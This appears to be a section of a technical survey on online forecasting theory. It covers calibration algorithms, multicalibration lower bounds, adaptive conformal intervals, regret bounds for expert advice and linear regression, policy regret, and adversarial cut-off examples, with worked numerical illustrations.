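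K29 can also produce exactly calibrated forecasts if the forecaster rounds its output at random. She computes a forecast, then announces one of the two grid values on either side of it, with the nearer value more likely. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. Perdomo and Recht present this as a simplification of a method by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, though their printed formula has the two probabilities swapped.

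The probability that p is rounded to the grid value g is the height at p of a tent-shaped weight centred on g. This weight is continuous, and K29 keeps its error small under continuous weights. The expected error on days when the announced forecast is g is almost the same as K29's error under this weight, so it is small too.

Perdomo and Recht bound the error separately for each grid value. One can bound the sum by giving the K29* algorithm of the previous section the m + 1 tents as its features:

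1. At any p, the tents' heights add up to 1, so the feature list has length at most 1. K29* then keeps the length of its list of running totals to at most √T/2. A list of m + 1 numbers with that length has absolute values that add up to at most √((m + 1)T)/2.
2. Random rounding makes the actual totals differ from their expected values. The expected sum of these differences is at most √((m + 1)T/2), again provided the outcome is fixed before the draw.
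3. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2m) on average, which adds at most T/(2m).

For a million rounds and steps of one point, the expected calibration error is at most about 17,100, or 0.017 per round.

### How small the total error can be

A finer grid reduces the rounding error, T/m, but leaves fewer days in each group, which increases the chance variation, of order √(mT). Choosing m of order T^(1/3) balances the two and gives a total error of order T^(2/3). This was the best known rate for more than two decades. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of rain each day gets no better rate if she rounds it to a grid.

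The forecaster can do better by announcing probabilities that she knows are slightly wrong. Suppose it has rained too often on the days when she said 60 per cent, and tonight the true probability is 50 per cent. If she says 60 per cent again, tonight's expected error partly cancels the earlier error. Because errors can cancel in this way, she can use a coarser grid of forecasts, and having fewer distinct forecasts reduces chance variation.

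*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) studies these cancellations through a game on a row of n cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. One player points to an empty cell. The other puts a plus or a minus in it, and may erase any minus to its left and any plus to its right. A plus stands for days when it rained more often than forecast, so the forecaster can correct it when the true probability lies further to the left. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few.

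In the paper, the second player's strategy repeatedly divides the row in half. When a move in the right half has erased many minuses on the left, the second player favours minuses from then on, because there is now room for more of them. This keeps the number of remaining signs below order n^(1−ε) after n rounds, for some small ε, so some forecaster has an expected calibration error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

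The proof relies on the minimax theorem, which says that a player in a finite zero-sum game can guarantee as high an expected payoff by committing to a random strategy first as by replying to the opponent's known random strategy. The proof can therefore assume that the forecaster sees the adversary's probability of rain, then drop this assumption at the end. This shows that a good forecaster exists but doesn't provide a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) provides one that replaces the unknown probability with an estimate and corrects for the resulting errors. It takes on the order of T^(7/2) log T steps for T forecasts, which is more than 10^14 for 10,000 forecasts.

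Neither result gives a number for the exponent. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) simplifies the strategy and proves a bound of order T^0.662942288, the best known in late 2026. If the constants were equal, this bound would be only about 5 per cent lower than the T^(2/3) bound after a million rounds, and it would take about 10^81 rounds to fall to half of it.

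Fair coin tosses give a lower bound of order √T on the error. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389, using a sequence that does not depend on the forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* still lists this as the best lower bound in November 2026. For a million rounds, the powers of T in the best lower and upper bounds are about 1,800 and 9,500. The √T rate for smooth calibration, from the previous section, gives 1,000.

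### Calibration within groups of inputs

Multicalibration combines exact calibration with resolution by requiring the forecaster to be calibrated within each of several groups of days, such as summer and winter. The groups may overlap.

If there are only a few groups and they depend only on the input, this is hardly more difficult. The forecaster sees the input before predicting, so she knows which groups the day belongs to and can run a separate copy of her algorithm for each combination of groups. Three groups have eight combinations, and if each copy's error grows like the two-thirds power of the number of days it handles, the split at most doubles the total error bound. With 30 groups, the factor could be as large as 1,024. Other algorithms avoid this growth and guarantee an error of about T^(2/3) times the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, on any sequence of inputs.

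*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this rate can't be improved in general, apart from logarithmic factors. In its simplest construction, the input is the true probability of rain. It cycles through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4, and each day's rain is drawn independently with that probability. There are three groups of days:

- days when the forecast is well above the input
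- days when it is well below
- days when it is close

An honest forecaster repeats the input as her forecast. Each value comes up about T^(2/3) times, so chance alone produces an error of order T^(1/3) for each value, and the errors across all values add up to order T^(2/3). With a million rounds and 100 values, the total error is about 3,800. To reduce it, she would have to announce wrong numbers on some days so that the errors cancel. But the first two groups collect exactly those days, so her deliberate errors add to the error measured in those groups.

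These groups depend on the forecast as well as the input. The same paper proves nearly the same bound with groups that depend only on the input, but the number of groups it needs grows like the cube of log T. Ordinary calibration can be done at a rate below T^(2/3), so multicalibration is strictly harder in both cases. The inputs in the construction follow a fixed schedule, and the forecaster can read the true probability from them, so the added difficulty does not come from inputs being chosen freely.

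### Intervals with a guaranteed miss rate

Now suppose the forecaster predicts the amount of rain and puts an interval around her prediction. The day's score is the distance between the prediction and the actual amount, so the interval misses when the score exceeds the interval's half-width. She wants the interval to miss on 10 per cent of days.

Conformal prediction, a standard way to choose the half-width, assumes the days are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores, so a half-width that covers 90 per cent of past scores covers the next one with about 90 per cent probability.

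Weather with seasons isn't exchangeable, and neither is an adversary's sequence. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a correction that works for every sequence. Let α be the target miss rate. On day t, the forecaster uses the half-width that a share α_t of past scores exceed. She then sets err_t to 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

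where γ is a fixed step size. A miss lowers α_t and so widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. If α_t is 0 or less, she uses an infinite interval, and if it is 1 or more, an empty one.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. An infinite interval can't miss, so α_t rises whenever it is 0 or less. An empty interval always misses, so α_t falls whenever it is 1 or more. No step is larger than γ, so α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
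2. Adding up the updates over T days gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses).
3. The miss rate therefore differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

With α = α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019. A closer look at step 1 shows that α_t stays between −0.045 and 1.005, so the number of misses is between 82 and 102.

A smaller γ makes the intervals steadier but weakens the guarantee. At γ = 0.005 the bound is 0.181, which is too large to be useful for a target of 0.1. At the larger γ = 0.05, three misses in a row at the start take α_t from 0.1 to −0.035, and the forecaster then gives infinite intervals for eight days.

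### Coverage without looking at the data

The proof uses only the fact that the intervals are infinite at one extreme and empty at the other, so it would still hold if the forecaster took her half-widths from another town's records.

She doesn't even need records, because she can give an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht analyse a similar method for one-sided intervals. It predicts the highest possible value when coverage so far is at or below target and the lowest when it is above. Over 1,000 days, its miss rate is within about 0.0009 of the target, a bound some twenty times tighter than 0.019. They conclude that this kind of coverage has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty, and credit Bastani and colleagues with a similar observation in 2022.

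Bastani and colleagues responded by requiring correct coverage within groups of inputs. This rules out a forecaster who misses every storm and makes up for it in dry months. But a forecaster can still cheat by keeping a separate nine-to-one rotation for each combination of groups. Their method therefore also requires correct coverage among days whose intervals have the same half-width. The rotation fails this requirement because its coverage is 100% on days with infinite intervals and zero on days with empty ones.

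Such a test is also sharp, and no deterministic forecaster can pass it, by an argument like the one for the rain rule. Reality sees the interval and then picks an amount outside it if there is one. Every half-width then has a miss rate of 0 or 100 per cent, never 10, so the forecaster has to randomise here too.

Another remedy charges for width. Suppose a day costs 0.9 for every millimetre by which the score exceeds the half-width, or 0.1 for every millimetre by which the half-width exceeds the score. On any record, the cheapest fixed half-width is one that about 10 per cent of the scores exceed. The forecaster can now update the half-width r_t directly, by

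r_{t+1} = r_t + η(err_t − 0.1).

If no score exceeds 50 mm, the three-step argument above still bounds the miss rate. The update is also a step of gradient descent on the cost. Each day, the squared distance from r_t to any fixed half-width r falls by at least 2η times the difference between her cost and the cost of using r, minus 0.81η². Summing this over T days shows that her average cost exceeds that of the best fixed half-width by at most 50²/(2ηT) + 0.405η. For 10,000 days and η = 0.56, her miss rate is within one percentage point of the target and her average cost is within 0.45 of that of the best fixed half-width. If every score were 2 mm, rotating between half-widths of 50 mm and zero would have an average daily cost of 4.5, while a fixed half-width of 2 mm would have zero cost.

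The margin of 0.45 depends on the largest possible score, so it is weak when scores are usually tiny. A guarantee relative to the narrowest adequate interval would be better, but a deterministic forecaster can't combine it with the right miss rate on every sequence. Suppose that over 1,000 days the total width of her intervals may be at most 100 times the total width of the narrowest fixed interval that misses no more than 100 outcomes. On each of the first 100 days, Reality picks 0 or 0.000001, whichever her interval leaves out. If all later outcomes were 0, the single point 0 would be an adequate interval of zero width, so her intervals must also have zero width and she misses every time. On each of the next 100 days, Reality picks 0 or 1 in the same way, and after that always 0. The interval from 0 to 0.000001 is now adequate, which limits her total width to 0.1. She can't cover both 0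 and 1 on any day, so she misses another 100 times, which brings her miss rate to at least 20 per cent, twice her target of 10 per cent.

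## Doing as well as the best rule in a benchmark class

The charge for width in the previous section led to a comparison between the forecaster's cost and that of the best fixed half-width. Regret extends the comparison to rules that use the inputs. A rule D maps each input x to a forecast D(x). If ℓ is the loss function, the forecaster's regret against D over T rounds is

[ℓ(p_1, y_1) + … + ℓ(p_T, y_T)] − [ℓ(D(x_1), y_1) + … + ℓ(D(x_T), y_T)].

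Her regret against a benchmark class is her regret against whichever rule in the class has the smallest total loss.

Regret compares the forecaster's total loss with the best rule's total loss on the same record, so computing it requires no probability law. If the record includes 1,000 evenings of unusually low pressure, the benchmark rules have to forecast on those evenings too. No forecaster can guarantee a small total loss, because an adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, which keeps the forecaster's squared loss at 0.25 a round or more. But if the forecaster's regret is low, no rule in the class did much better on that record.

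The Bayesian mixture of candidate laws already had a regret bound for log-loss. Other losses need a different way of weighting the candidates.

### Combining experts

Suppose that every evening N experts each announce a forecast before the forecaster announces hers. In *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2018) describe the pool of experts as taking the place of the statistical assumptions made elsewhere in learning theory.

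Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and be convex in the forecast, which means that averaging several forecasts never gives a larger loss than the average of their losses. Squared loss and absolute loss, |p − y|, both qualify. The forecaster gives expert k the weight exp(−ηL_k), where L_k is his total loss so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. She then announces the weighted average of the forecasts. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, gives a short proof that this works. With a constant learning rate, it runs as follows:

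1. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at N. Each round multiplies expert k's weight by exp(−η × his loss in that round).
2. By Hoeffding's lemma, the round therefore multiplies W by at most exp(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the weighted average of the experts' losses.
3. By convexity, the forecaster's own loss is at most a. After T rounds with total loss L, W is therefore at most N exp(−ηL + Tη²/8).
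4. W is also at least exp(−ηL_k) for every expert k. Taking logarithms gives L − L_k ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

Choosing η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the right-hand side equal to √((T/2) ln N). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 152, or 0.015 per round. With a million experts, it would rise only to 263. If losses range up to L instead of 1, the bound is multiplied by L. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses this version for bidders.

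This learning rate depends on T, so the forecaster has to know the number of rounds in advance. If she doesn't, she can use √(4 ln N/n) in round n. Chernov proves that her regret after T rounds is then at most √(T ln N), for every T. In the example this bound is 215, compared with 304 for the standard textbook's bound for an unknown T.

Neither the algorithm nor the proof uses the input x_n, which affects the forecaster only through the experts' predictions. One expert may study the radar, another may consult an almanac, and a third may ignore the data and always predict 30 per cent. The experts can change their methods daily, and Reality can choose the inputs to mislead them.

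For absolute loss, no algorithm can avoid regret of order √T. If one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and fair coin tosses decide the outcomes, any forecaster loses 1/2 a round on average. Over 10,000 rounds, the forecaster's expected loss is 5,000. The better expert loses about 40 less than that on average, because the number of heads differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average. The upper bound on regret for two experts over the same number of rounds is 59.

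Squared loss allows a much smaller regret bound. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2018) proves that regret is at most (ln N)/2 for N experts, or about 2.3 for 100 experts, however many rounds there are. The proof uses the sum of exp(2(L − L_k)) over all experts, which starts at N. If the outcome had the probability the forecaster announces, the expected value of this sum would not rise. As with Skeptic's capital in defensive forecasting, some forecast therefore keeps the sum from rising whatever the outcome. If the forecaster always chooses such a forecast, neither the sum nor any of its terms exceeds N, so 2(L − L_k) is at most ln N. Vovk's older Aggregating Algorithm has the same guarantee, and Chernov and colleagues show that the two methods make the same predictions. A plain weighted average of the experts' forecasts has a bound four times as large.

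Vovk's version also lets an expert's advice depend on the forecaster's own forecast, provided the dependence is continuous. People tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so a useful expert would move the forecaster's probability towards 1/2. If the forecaster has low regret against this expert, she can't have been badly overconfident for long.

### Linear rules

A linear rule multiplies each of the d readings in x by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Its forecast is written ⟨u, x⟩, where u is the list of coefficients. There are infinitely many such rules, so a bound that contains ln N is useless. The outcome can now be any number between −Y and Y, and the loss is the squared error.

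Vovk, and independently Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth, published the standard method in 2001. On evening n, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster takes these steps:

1. She reads x_n and computes A_n = λI + x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant.
2. She computes θ_n = A_n⁻¹(y_1x_1 + … + y_{n−1}x_{n−1}) and forecasts p_n = ⟨θ_n, x_n⟩.
3. She learns y_n.

Ridge regression, the usual stabilised form of least squares, uses A_{n−1} in step 2. She instead adds tonight's input to the matrix before she forecasts, and so in effect fits the past data together with an imaginary outcome of 0 for tonight. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning: A Modern Introduction Using Convex Optimization*, describes this as hallucinating a label of 0. The imaginary outcome pulls the forecast towards 0, most strongly when tonight's input is unlike the earlier ones.

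Suppose there is one reading each evening, λ is 1, and on each of the past four evenings the reading was 1 and 3 mm of rain followed. If tonight's reading is again 1, ridge regression predicts 12/5 = 2.4 mm and the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster predicts 12/6 = 2 mm. If tonight's reading is 10, ridge regression predicts 24 mm, while the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster predicts 12 × 10/105, or about 1.1 mm. If it never rains more than 5 mm, ridge regression's squared loss that evening is at least 361, while the other forecaster's is at most 15. An adversary who picks the inputs can exploit such large extrapolations.

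Her regret grows only logarithmically. To prove this, let V_n be the smallest value over all u of λ‖u‖² plus the total squared loss of the rule u up to round n. Let b_n = y_1x_1 + … + y_nx_n, q_n = x_nᵀA_n⁻¹x_n and h_n = x_nᵀA_{n−1}⁻¹x_n.

1. Minimising over u gives V_n = y_1² + … + y_n² − b_nᵀA_n⁻¹b_n.
2. Subtracting V_{n−1} and simplifying gives (y_n − p_n)² = V_n − V_{n−1} + q_ny_n² − h_np_n².
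3. The last term only helps her, so one can drop it. Adding up the rounds, her total loss is at most V_T + Y²(q_1 + … + q_T).
4. A standard identity for determinants gives q_n = 1 − det A_{n−1}/det A_n, which is at most ln(det A_n/det A_{n−1}). The sum of the q_n is therefore at most ln(det A_T/det A_0).
5. If no input is longer than R, this logarithm is at most d ln(1 + R²T/(λd)).

For every u, her regret is therefore at most

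λ‖u‖² + dY² ln(1 + R²T/(λd)).

The proof shows why she needs tonight's input before forecasting. The number q_n is always below 1, even for an extreme input. If she used the old matrix, h_n would replace q_n. For the reading of 10 in the example, q_n is 0.95 and h_n is 20.

With five readings, 10,000 rounds and R = Y = λ = 1, the logarithmic term is 5 ln 2,001, or about 38. The regret against any rule whose coefficient vector has length 1 is then at most about 39, or 0.004 per round. After a million rounds, it is at most about 62. These bounds hold for any inputs within the length limit, even inputs that depend on the forecaster's past forecasts.

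Orabona notes that this regret is the best possible up to a constant factor. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) emphasizes that the method works without knowledge of R, Y or T. *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) extends the bound to vector outcomes by summing it over the coordinates. The bound still depends on the size of the inputs, though only logarithmically, and it becomes infinite as λ tends to 0. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) removes both limitations but requires a smoothness assumption.

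The logarithm of the determinants, which also appeared in the confidence intervals for coefficients under adaptive inputs, bounds the regret here. So even if a selector like Lattimore's hides a coefficient, it can't make the forecaster's predictions much worse than those of the best linear rule.

Defensive forecasting can also compete with linear rules, but its usual bound grows like √T. For yes-or-no outcomes and a rule that forecasts h_n = ⟨w, x_n⟩, expanding the squares gives

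(y_n − p_n)² − (y_n − h_n)² = 2(h_n − p_n)(y_n − p_n) − (h_n − p_n)².

The regret is thus at most twice the sum of the errors, each weighted by h_n − p_n. This weight is a combination of the forecast and the readings, so K29* keeps this total small if it uses those as its features. For inputs and coefficient vectors of length at most 1, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200. Perdomo and Recht's argument isn't specific to squared loss, and it gives a bound of 1,039 in this case. Even 200 is five times the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth bound, and the ratio grows to about 32 after a million rounds.

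Perdomo and Recht point out that the √T version lets the forecaster combine the features that produce calibration with those that produce low regret, so that a single sequence of forecasts has both properties.

### Every continuous rule at once

Vovk proved in 2006 that one algorithm can compete with every continuous rule, not just the linear ones. His algorithm is universally consistent, which means that for each continuous rule, any excess of the algorithm's average loss over the rule's tends to zero. This guarantee applies whenever the inputs and outcomes stay within some compact set, which for numerical data means a closed and bounded region. The theorem requires a loss that is continuous, convex in the prediction, and unbounded as the prediction tends to infinity.

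The forecaster does not need to know the region in advance. She starts with one and switches to a larger one whenever the data fall outside it. If the data are bounded, this scheme guarantees a finite number of switches.

The proof combines the forecasts of K29 and its relatives with the oldest advice in decision theory, to minimise expected loss. Suppose a farmer can cover any share g of his hay. Covering all of it costs 1, while leaving it all uncovered costs 3 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is p, his expected loss is g + 3p(1 − g), so he should cover everything when p is above 1/3 and nothing when it is below. A benchmark rule D now maps the evening's readings to a share of hay. The argument has four steps:

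1. The farmer gets a forecast p_n each evening from an algorithm whose average weighted error tends to zero for every continuous weight f(p, x). He picks the share with the smallest expected loss under p_n.
2. In each round, his actual loss minus his expected loss is y_n − p_n multiplied by the difference between his loss in rain and his loss in dry weather. This difference is a weight that depends on the forecast, so his average actual loss approaches his average expected loss.
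3. His expected loss is never larger than that of D, because he chose the smallest available.
4. D's actual loss minus its expected loss is also y_n − p_n multiplied by a weight, which depends only on the input. D's average expected loss therefore approaches its average actual loss.

Together, the steps imply that the farmer's average loss is at most D's plus an amount that tends to zero. He treats the forecasts as true probabilities, but the bound holds even if no true probabilities exist. Step 2 relies on calibration and step 4 on resolution, so calibration alone is not enough. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated, but the farmer would cover his hay every night and lose 1 a day. A rule that distinguishes odd days from even ones would lose 1 only every other day.

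Step 2 has a gap because the weight must be continuous, but the farmer's choice jumps from covering nothing to covering everything at p = 1/3, where both are equally good. Vovk solves this by using a nearly optimal choice that varies continuously with the forecast. If the farmer increases the covered share steadily as the forecast rises from one percentage point below 1/3 to one point above, his expected loss is never more than 0.004 above the minimum.

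The farmer can cover part of the hay only because the loss is convex in the share covered. A farmer with a single indivisible tarpaulin has to randomise, covering the hay with probability g. Vovk shows that the guarantee then holds with probability one against continuous rules, including those that randomise.

The theorem covers every rule in the benchmark class, but the regret per round can shrink much more slowly against some rules than others. Vovk also proves that after T rounds the total regret is at most a constant times (C + 1)√T, plus 1. C measures how complicated the rule's losses are as a function of the input and outcome, and it is large for a rule that reacts sharply to small changes in the readings. If the loss has range 1 and the kernel's constant is also 1, the constant in the bound is √5. Against a rule with C = 10, the farmer then needs about six million rounds before the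 bound falls below 0.01 per round.

Chernov and colleagues compare these results with bounds for the Aggregating Algorithm when the experts are all the functions in some class. The known bounds are better for defensive forecasting when the class is large and contains fairly rough functions, and better for the Aggregating Algorithm when the class is small and its functions are very smooth. Both approaches need restrictions on the benchmark rules, because even a rule with a single jump can be impossible to compete with.

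### Low regret against a poor benchmark

Regret does not measure how well the benchmark itself predicts. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* describes a sequence in which the outcome is −1 for the first half and +1 for the second. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the only input is the constant 1, so each linear rule forecasts the same number in every round. The best of these rules always forecasts 0, which gives a squared loss of 1 per round and 10,000 in total.

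The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster's predictions quickly approach −1. After the change they rise slowly, reaching only about 0 by the end. Its total loss is also about 10,000, so it has almost no regret. A forecaster that predicted 0 in the first round and then repeated the last outcome would have lost 1 in the first round and 4 at the change, for a total of 5.

The forecaster can fix this by making the previous outcome an input, since the theorem allows inputs to depend on earlier outcomes. The rule "repeat the last outcome" is then linear, with a coefficient of 1 on that input, and her bound guarantees a total loss of at most 5 + 1 + 2 ln 10,001, or about 24.

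But she had to think of that input. Each further input increases the regret bound, and however many she includes, some simple pattern will remain outside the class. More generally, as Perdomo and Recht point out, nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data. A regret bound guarantees good forecasts only if some rule in the class predicts well, and judging whether one will takes knowledge of the subject.

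This objection limits what a regret bound can guarantee, but the bound is still useful. A meteorologist may be confident that some combination of five readings predicts rain tolerably well without knowing which one. The bound then guarantees that the total loss of her forecasts over 10,000 days will exceed that of the best combination by at most 39, without any assumption about how the readings arise.

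### When choices change what happens next

Comparing losses on the same sequence is fair only if the decision maker's choices don't affect the rest of the sequence. Vovk calls such a decision maker small, and one whose choices do affect it big. For example, someone who buys a few shares is small, while a fund whose orders move the price is big.

A forecaster's predictions can affect the inputs she receives even if they don't affect the outcomes. In the earlier example, the station takes an extra midnight reading whenever she forecasts close to 50 per cent. A rule that often forecasts 50 per cent would have triggered many more readings than she did, and might have forecast much better with them. But when we calculate her regret, we score the forecasts the rule would make from only the readings that her own forecasts produced.

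Vovk's example of a decision maker whom Reality copies shows how large the discrepancy can be. He believes that Reality always chooses 0, so he always chooses 0 and loses 1 a round. If he had always chosen 1, he would have lost nothing. But on the recorded sequence of zeros, the rule "always choose 1" would have lost 2 a round, so his regret against the two constant rules is zero. Vovk's explanation is that he exploited his theory without exploring. Choosing 1 even once would have refuted the theory, though the theory made that choice look foolish.

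*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes a different measure, policy regret, for cases where the adversary reacts to the player's actions. The loss in round n is a function f_n(a_1, …, a_n) of all the player's actions so far, which allows for any way the adversary might react. Ordinary regret compares the player's total loss with the sum of f_n(a_1, …, a_{n−1}, b), which replaces only the current action with b. This corresponds to a strange situation where the adversary reacts to a_1, a_2, … while the player secretly plays b. Policy regret compares the player's total loss with the sum of f_n(b, …, b), which is what he would have lost by playing b from the start.

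A player can even achieve low ordinary regret by, in the words of Arora and colleagues, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that the adversary responds to a certain action by giving every action a loss of 1, the maximum, in the next round. A player who keeps repeating that action suffers the maximum loss in every round after the first, but has almost no regret, because every other action has the same loss in those rounds.

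*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive. That is right for decision makers big enough to affect the inputs, but too strong in general. The same bounds also cover predicting the weather, which forecasts don't affect, so regret there measures how much better the best rule in the class would have done.

Low policy regret is impossible to guarantee without further conditions. If the player chooses action b in round 1 with probability p > 0, the adversary can assign zero loss in round 1 and then, in every later round, a loss of 1 if the first action was b and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas playing any other action throughout would have given zero loss. With two actions, one has probability at least 1/2, so the expected policy regret can be at least (T − 1)/2. The player's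 ordinary regret is zero, because nothing he does after round 1 changes the losses. No learning method can prevent the policy regret, because the player finds out that the first action mattered only after taking it.

Arora and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary has bounded memory, which means that the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The cost of switching from one action to another is an example with m = 1. Under this assumption, they can convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret:

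1. Divide the rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. Let the original algorithm choose one action for each batch, and repeat that action throughout the batch.
3. At the end of the batch, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the batch had been a single round.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are the same as if that action had always been played. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. With longer batches, old actions affect fewer rounds, but the algorithm updates less often.

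The conversion works even under bandit feedback, where the player sees only the loss of the action he took. Combined with Exp3, a version of exponential weights for this setting, it gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). For two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, batches of about 74 rounds minimize the bound at about 40,400, or 0.04 a round. Exp3's bound on ordinary regret is about 3,100. Arora and colleagues had no lower bounds for adversaries with bounded memory, so they didn't know whether the larger figure was unavoidable.

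A variant of Vovk's example shows how batches help. Suppose Reality copies the decision maker's previous choice instead of his current one, and the losses are halved so that they lie between 0 and 1. If he has been choosing 0, switching to 1 gives him a loss of 1 in that round, compared with 0.5 for staying at 0. A decision maker who judges each choice by its immediate loss will therefore stay at 0 and lose 500,000 over a million rounds. If he holds each choice for 74 rounds, a batch of ones brings a loss of at most 1 in its first round and none afterwards, an average of less than 0.014 a round, while a batch of zeros averages about 0.5. This difference gives the algorithm the evidence it needs to settle on 1.

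## Where freely chosen inputs make prediction impossible

The guarantee for continuous rules does not cover a rule such as "rain whenever the humidity is above 80 per cent", because its forecast jumps at the cut-off. Such rules are among the easiest to learn when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed law, but when an adversary picks the inputs, no forecaster can guarantee to predict nearly as well as the best of these rules.

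### Learning a cut-off from independent readings

Suppose each evening's input is the humidity x, a number between 0 and 1, and it rains the next day exactly when x is above a cut-off c that the forecaster doesn't know. Each evening she predicts rain or dry weather, and we count her mistakes. She predicts rain if the humidity is at least as high as on some earlier evening that was followed by rain, and dry weather otherwise.

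If the readings are independent draws from a fixed law, she will rarely be wrong, whatever the law is. The proof leaves out one reading at a time:

1. She never predicts rain wrongly, because a humidity at least as high as an earlier wet one is also above the cut-off. In round n she errs only if tonight's reading is above c but lower than every earlier wet reading.
2. A mistake therefore requires tonight's reading to be the lowest wet reading of all n so far.
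3. Every ordering of the n readings is equally likely, so the lowest wet one came tonight with probability at most 1/n.
4. Over 1,000 rounds, she expects at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 mistakes, or about 7.5.

If she uses a different rule for humidity between the highest dry reading and the lowest wet one so far, she may also err when tonight's reading is the highest dry one yet. Her chance of a mistake is then at most 2/n, and the expected number of mistakes is still below 15.

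*When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches a general version of this argument, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. The forecaster lists every pattern of outcomes that the rules in the benchmark class can produce on n + 1 inputs, and joins two patterns with an arrow if they differ at exactly one input. When she knows every outcome but one and two patterns remain possible, she picks the pattern the arrow points to. If at most d arrows leave each pattern, she can be wrong about at most d of the n + 1 inputs, so her chance of a mistake on the newest input is at most d/(n + 1).

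One can always choose the arrows so that d is the VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of outcomes. Cut-off rules have VC dimension 1, because none of them predicts rain at a lower humidity and a dry day at a higher one. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) notes that the method achieves the optimal order of expected error. But the bound applies to the average error. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) explains that the error can vary widely even when the leave-one-out error is small, and that Haussler and his co-authors ran their method several times to get a bound that holds with high probability.

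### An adversary who halves the interval

Reality now chooses the readings. It starts with a humidity of 1/2 and makes the forecaster's answer wrong. It then presents the midpoint of the interval that can still contain the cut-off, makes the answer wrong again, and continues in the same way.

| Round | Humidity | She says | Outcome | Cut-off lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | dry | rain | 0 and 1/2 |
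| 2 | 1/4 | rain | dry | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | rain | dry | 3/8 and 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | dry | rain | 3/8 and 7/16 |

After 1,000 rounds she has made 1,000 mistakes. The remaining interval has length 2^(−1,000), and any cut-off inside it would have predicted all 1,000 outcomes correctly, so her regret is 1,000. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses the same midpoints to show that the number of mistakes has no limit.

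Announcing probabilities doesn't help her, because Reality can still make every forecast miss by at least 1/2. Randomising doesn't help either, because Reality can decide each outcome by tossing a fair coin and then choose the matching midpoint as the next input. Her expected number of mistakes in 1,000 rounds is then 500, even though some cut-off makes none.

The coin-tossing version also shows that prediction can be impossible even when the inputs and outcomes have a joint distribution. Reality could equally well draw the cut-off uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start and let each outcome reveal the cut-off's next binary digit. The whole sequence then follows one probability law, but even a forecaster who knows this law expects to make 500 mistakes. The cut-off was easy to learn earlier because the readings were all drawn independently from a single distribution.

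In this game, the true probability of rain is 50 per cent every evening. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent keeps her total errors small, by the earlier martingale argument. She does badly only when compared with the best cut-off in hindsight.

### A discontinuous rule that defeats any forecaster

Vovk gives a version of this example that never ends. Forecasts γ_n and outcomes y_n now lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is |y_n − γ_n|. Let sign(γ) be 1 if γ is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Reality plays

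x_n = sign(γ_1)/3 + sign(γ_2)/3² + … + sign(γ_{n−1})/3^(n−1), y_n = −sign(γ_n).

The forecaster loses at least 1 in every round. But the rule that forecasts −1 below c and 1 from c upwards, where c is the sum of the infinite series, has no loss. The difference c − x_n is sign(γ_n)/3^n plus later terms that add up to at most half that size, so the input x_n is below c exactly when γ_n is zero or more, which is exactly when the outcome is −1.

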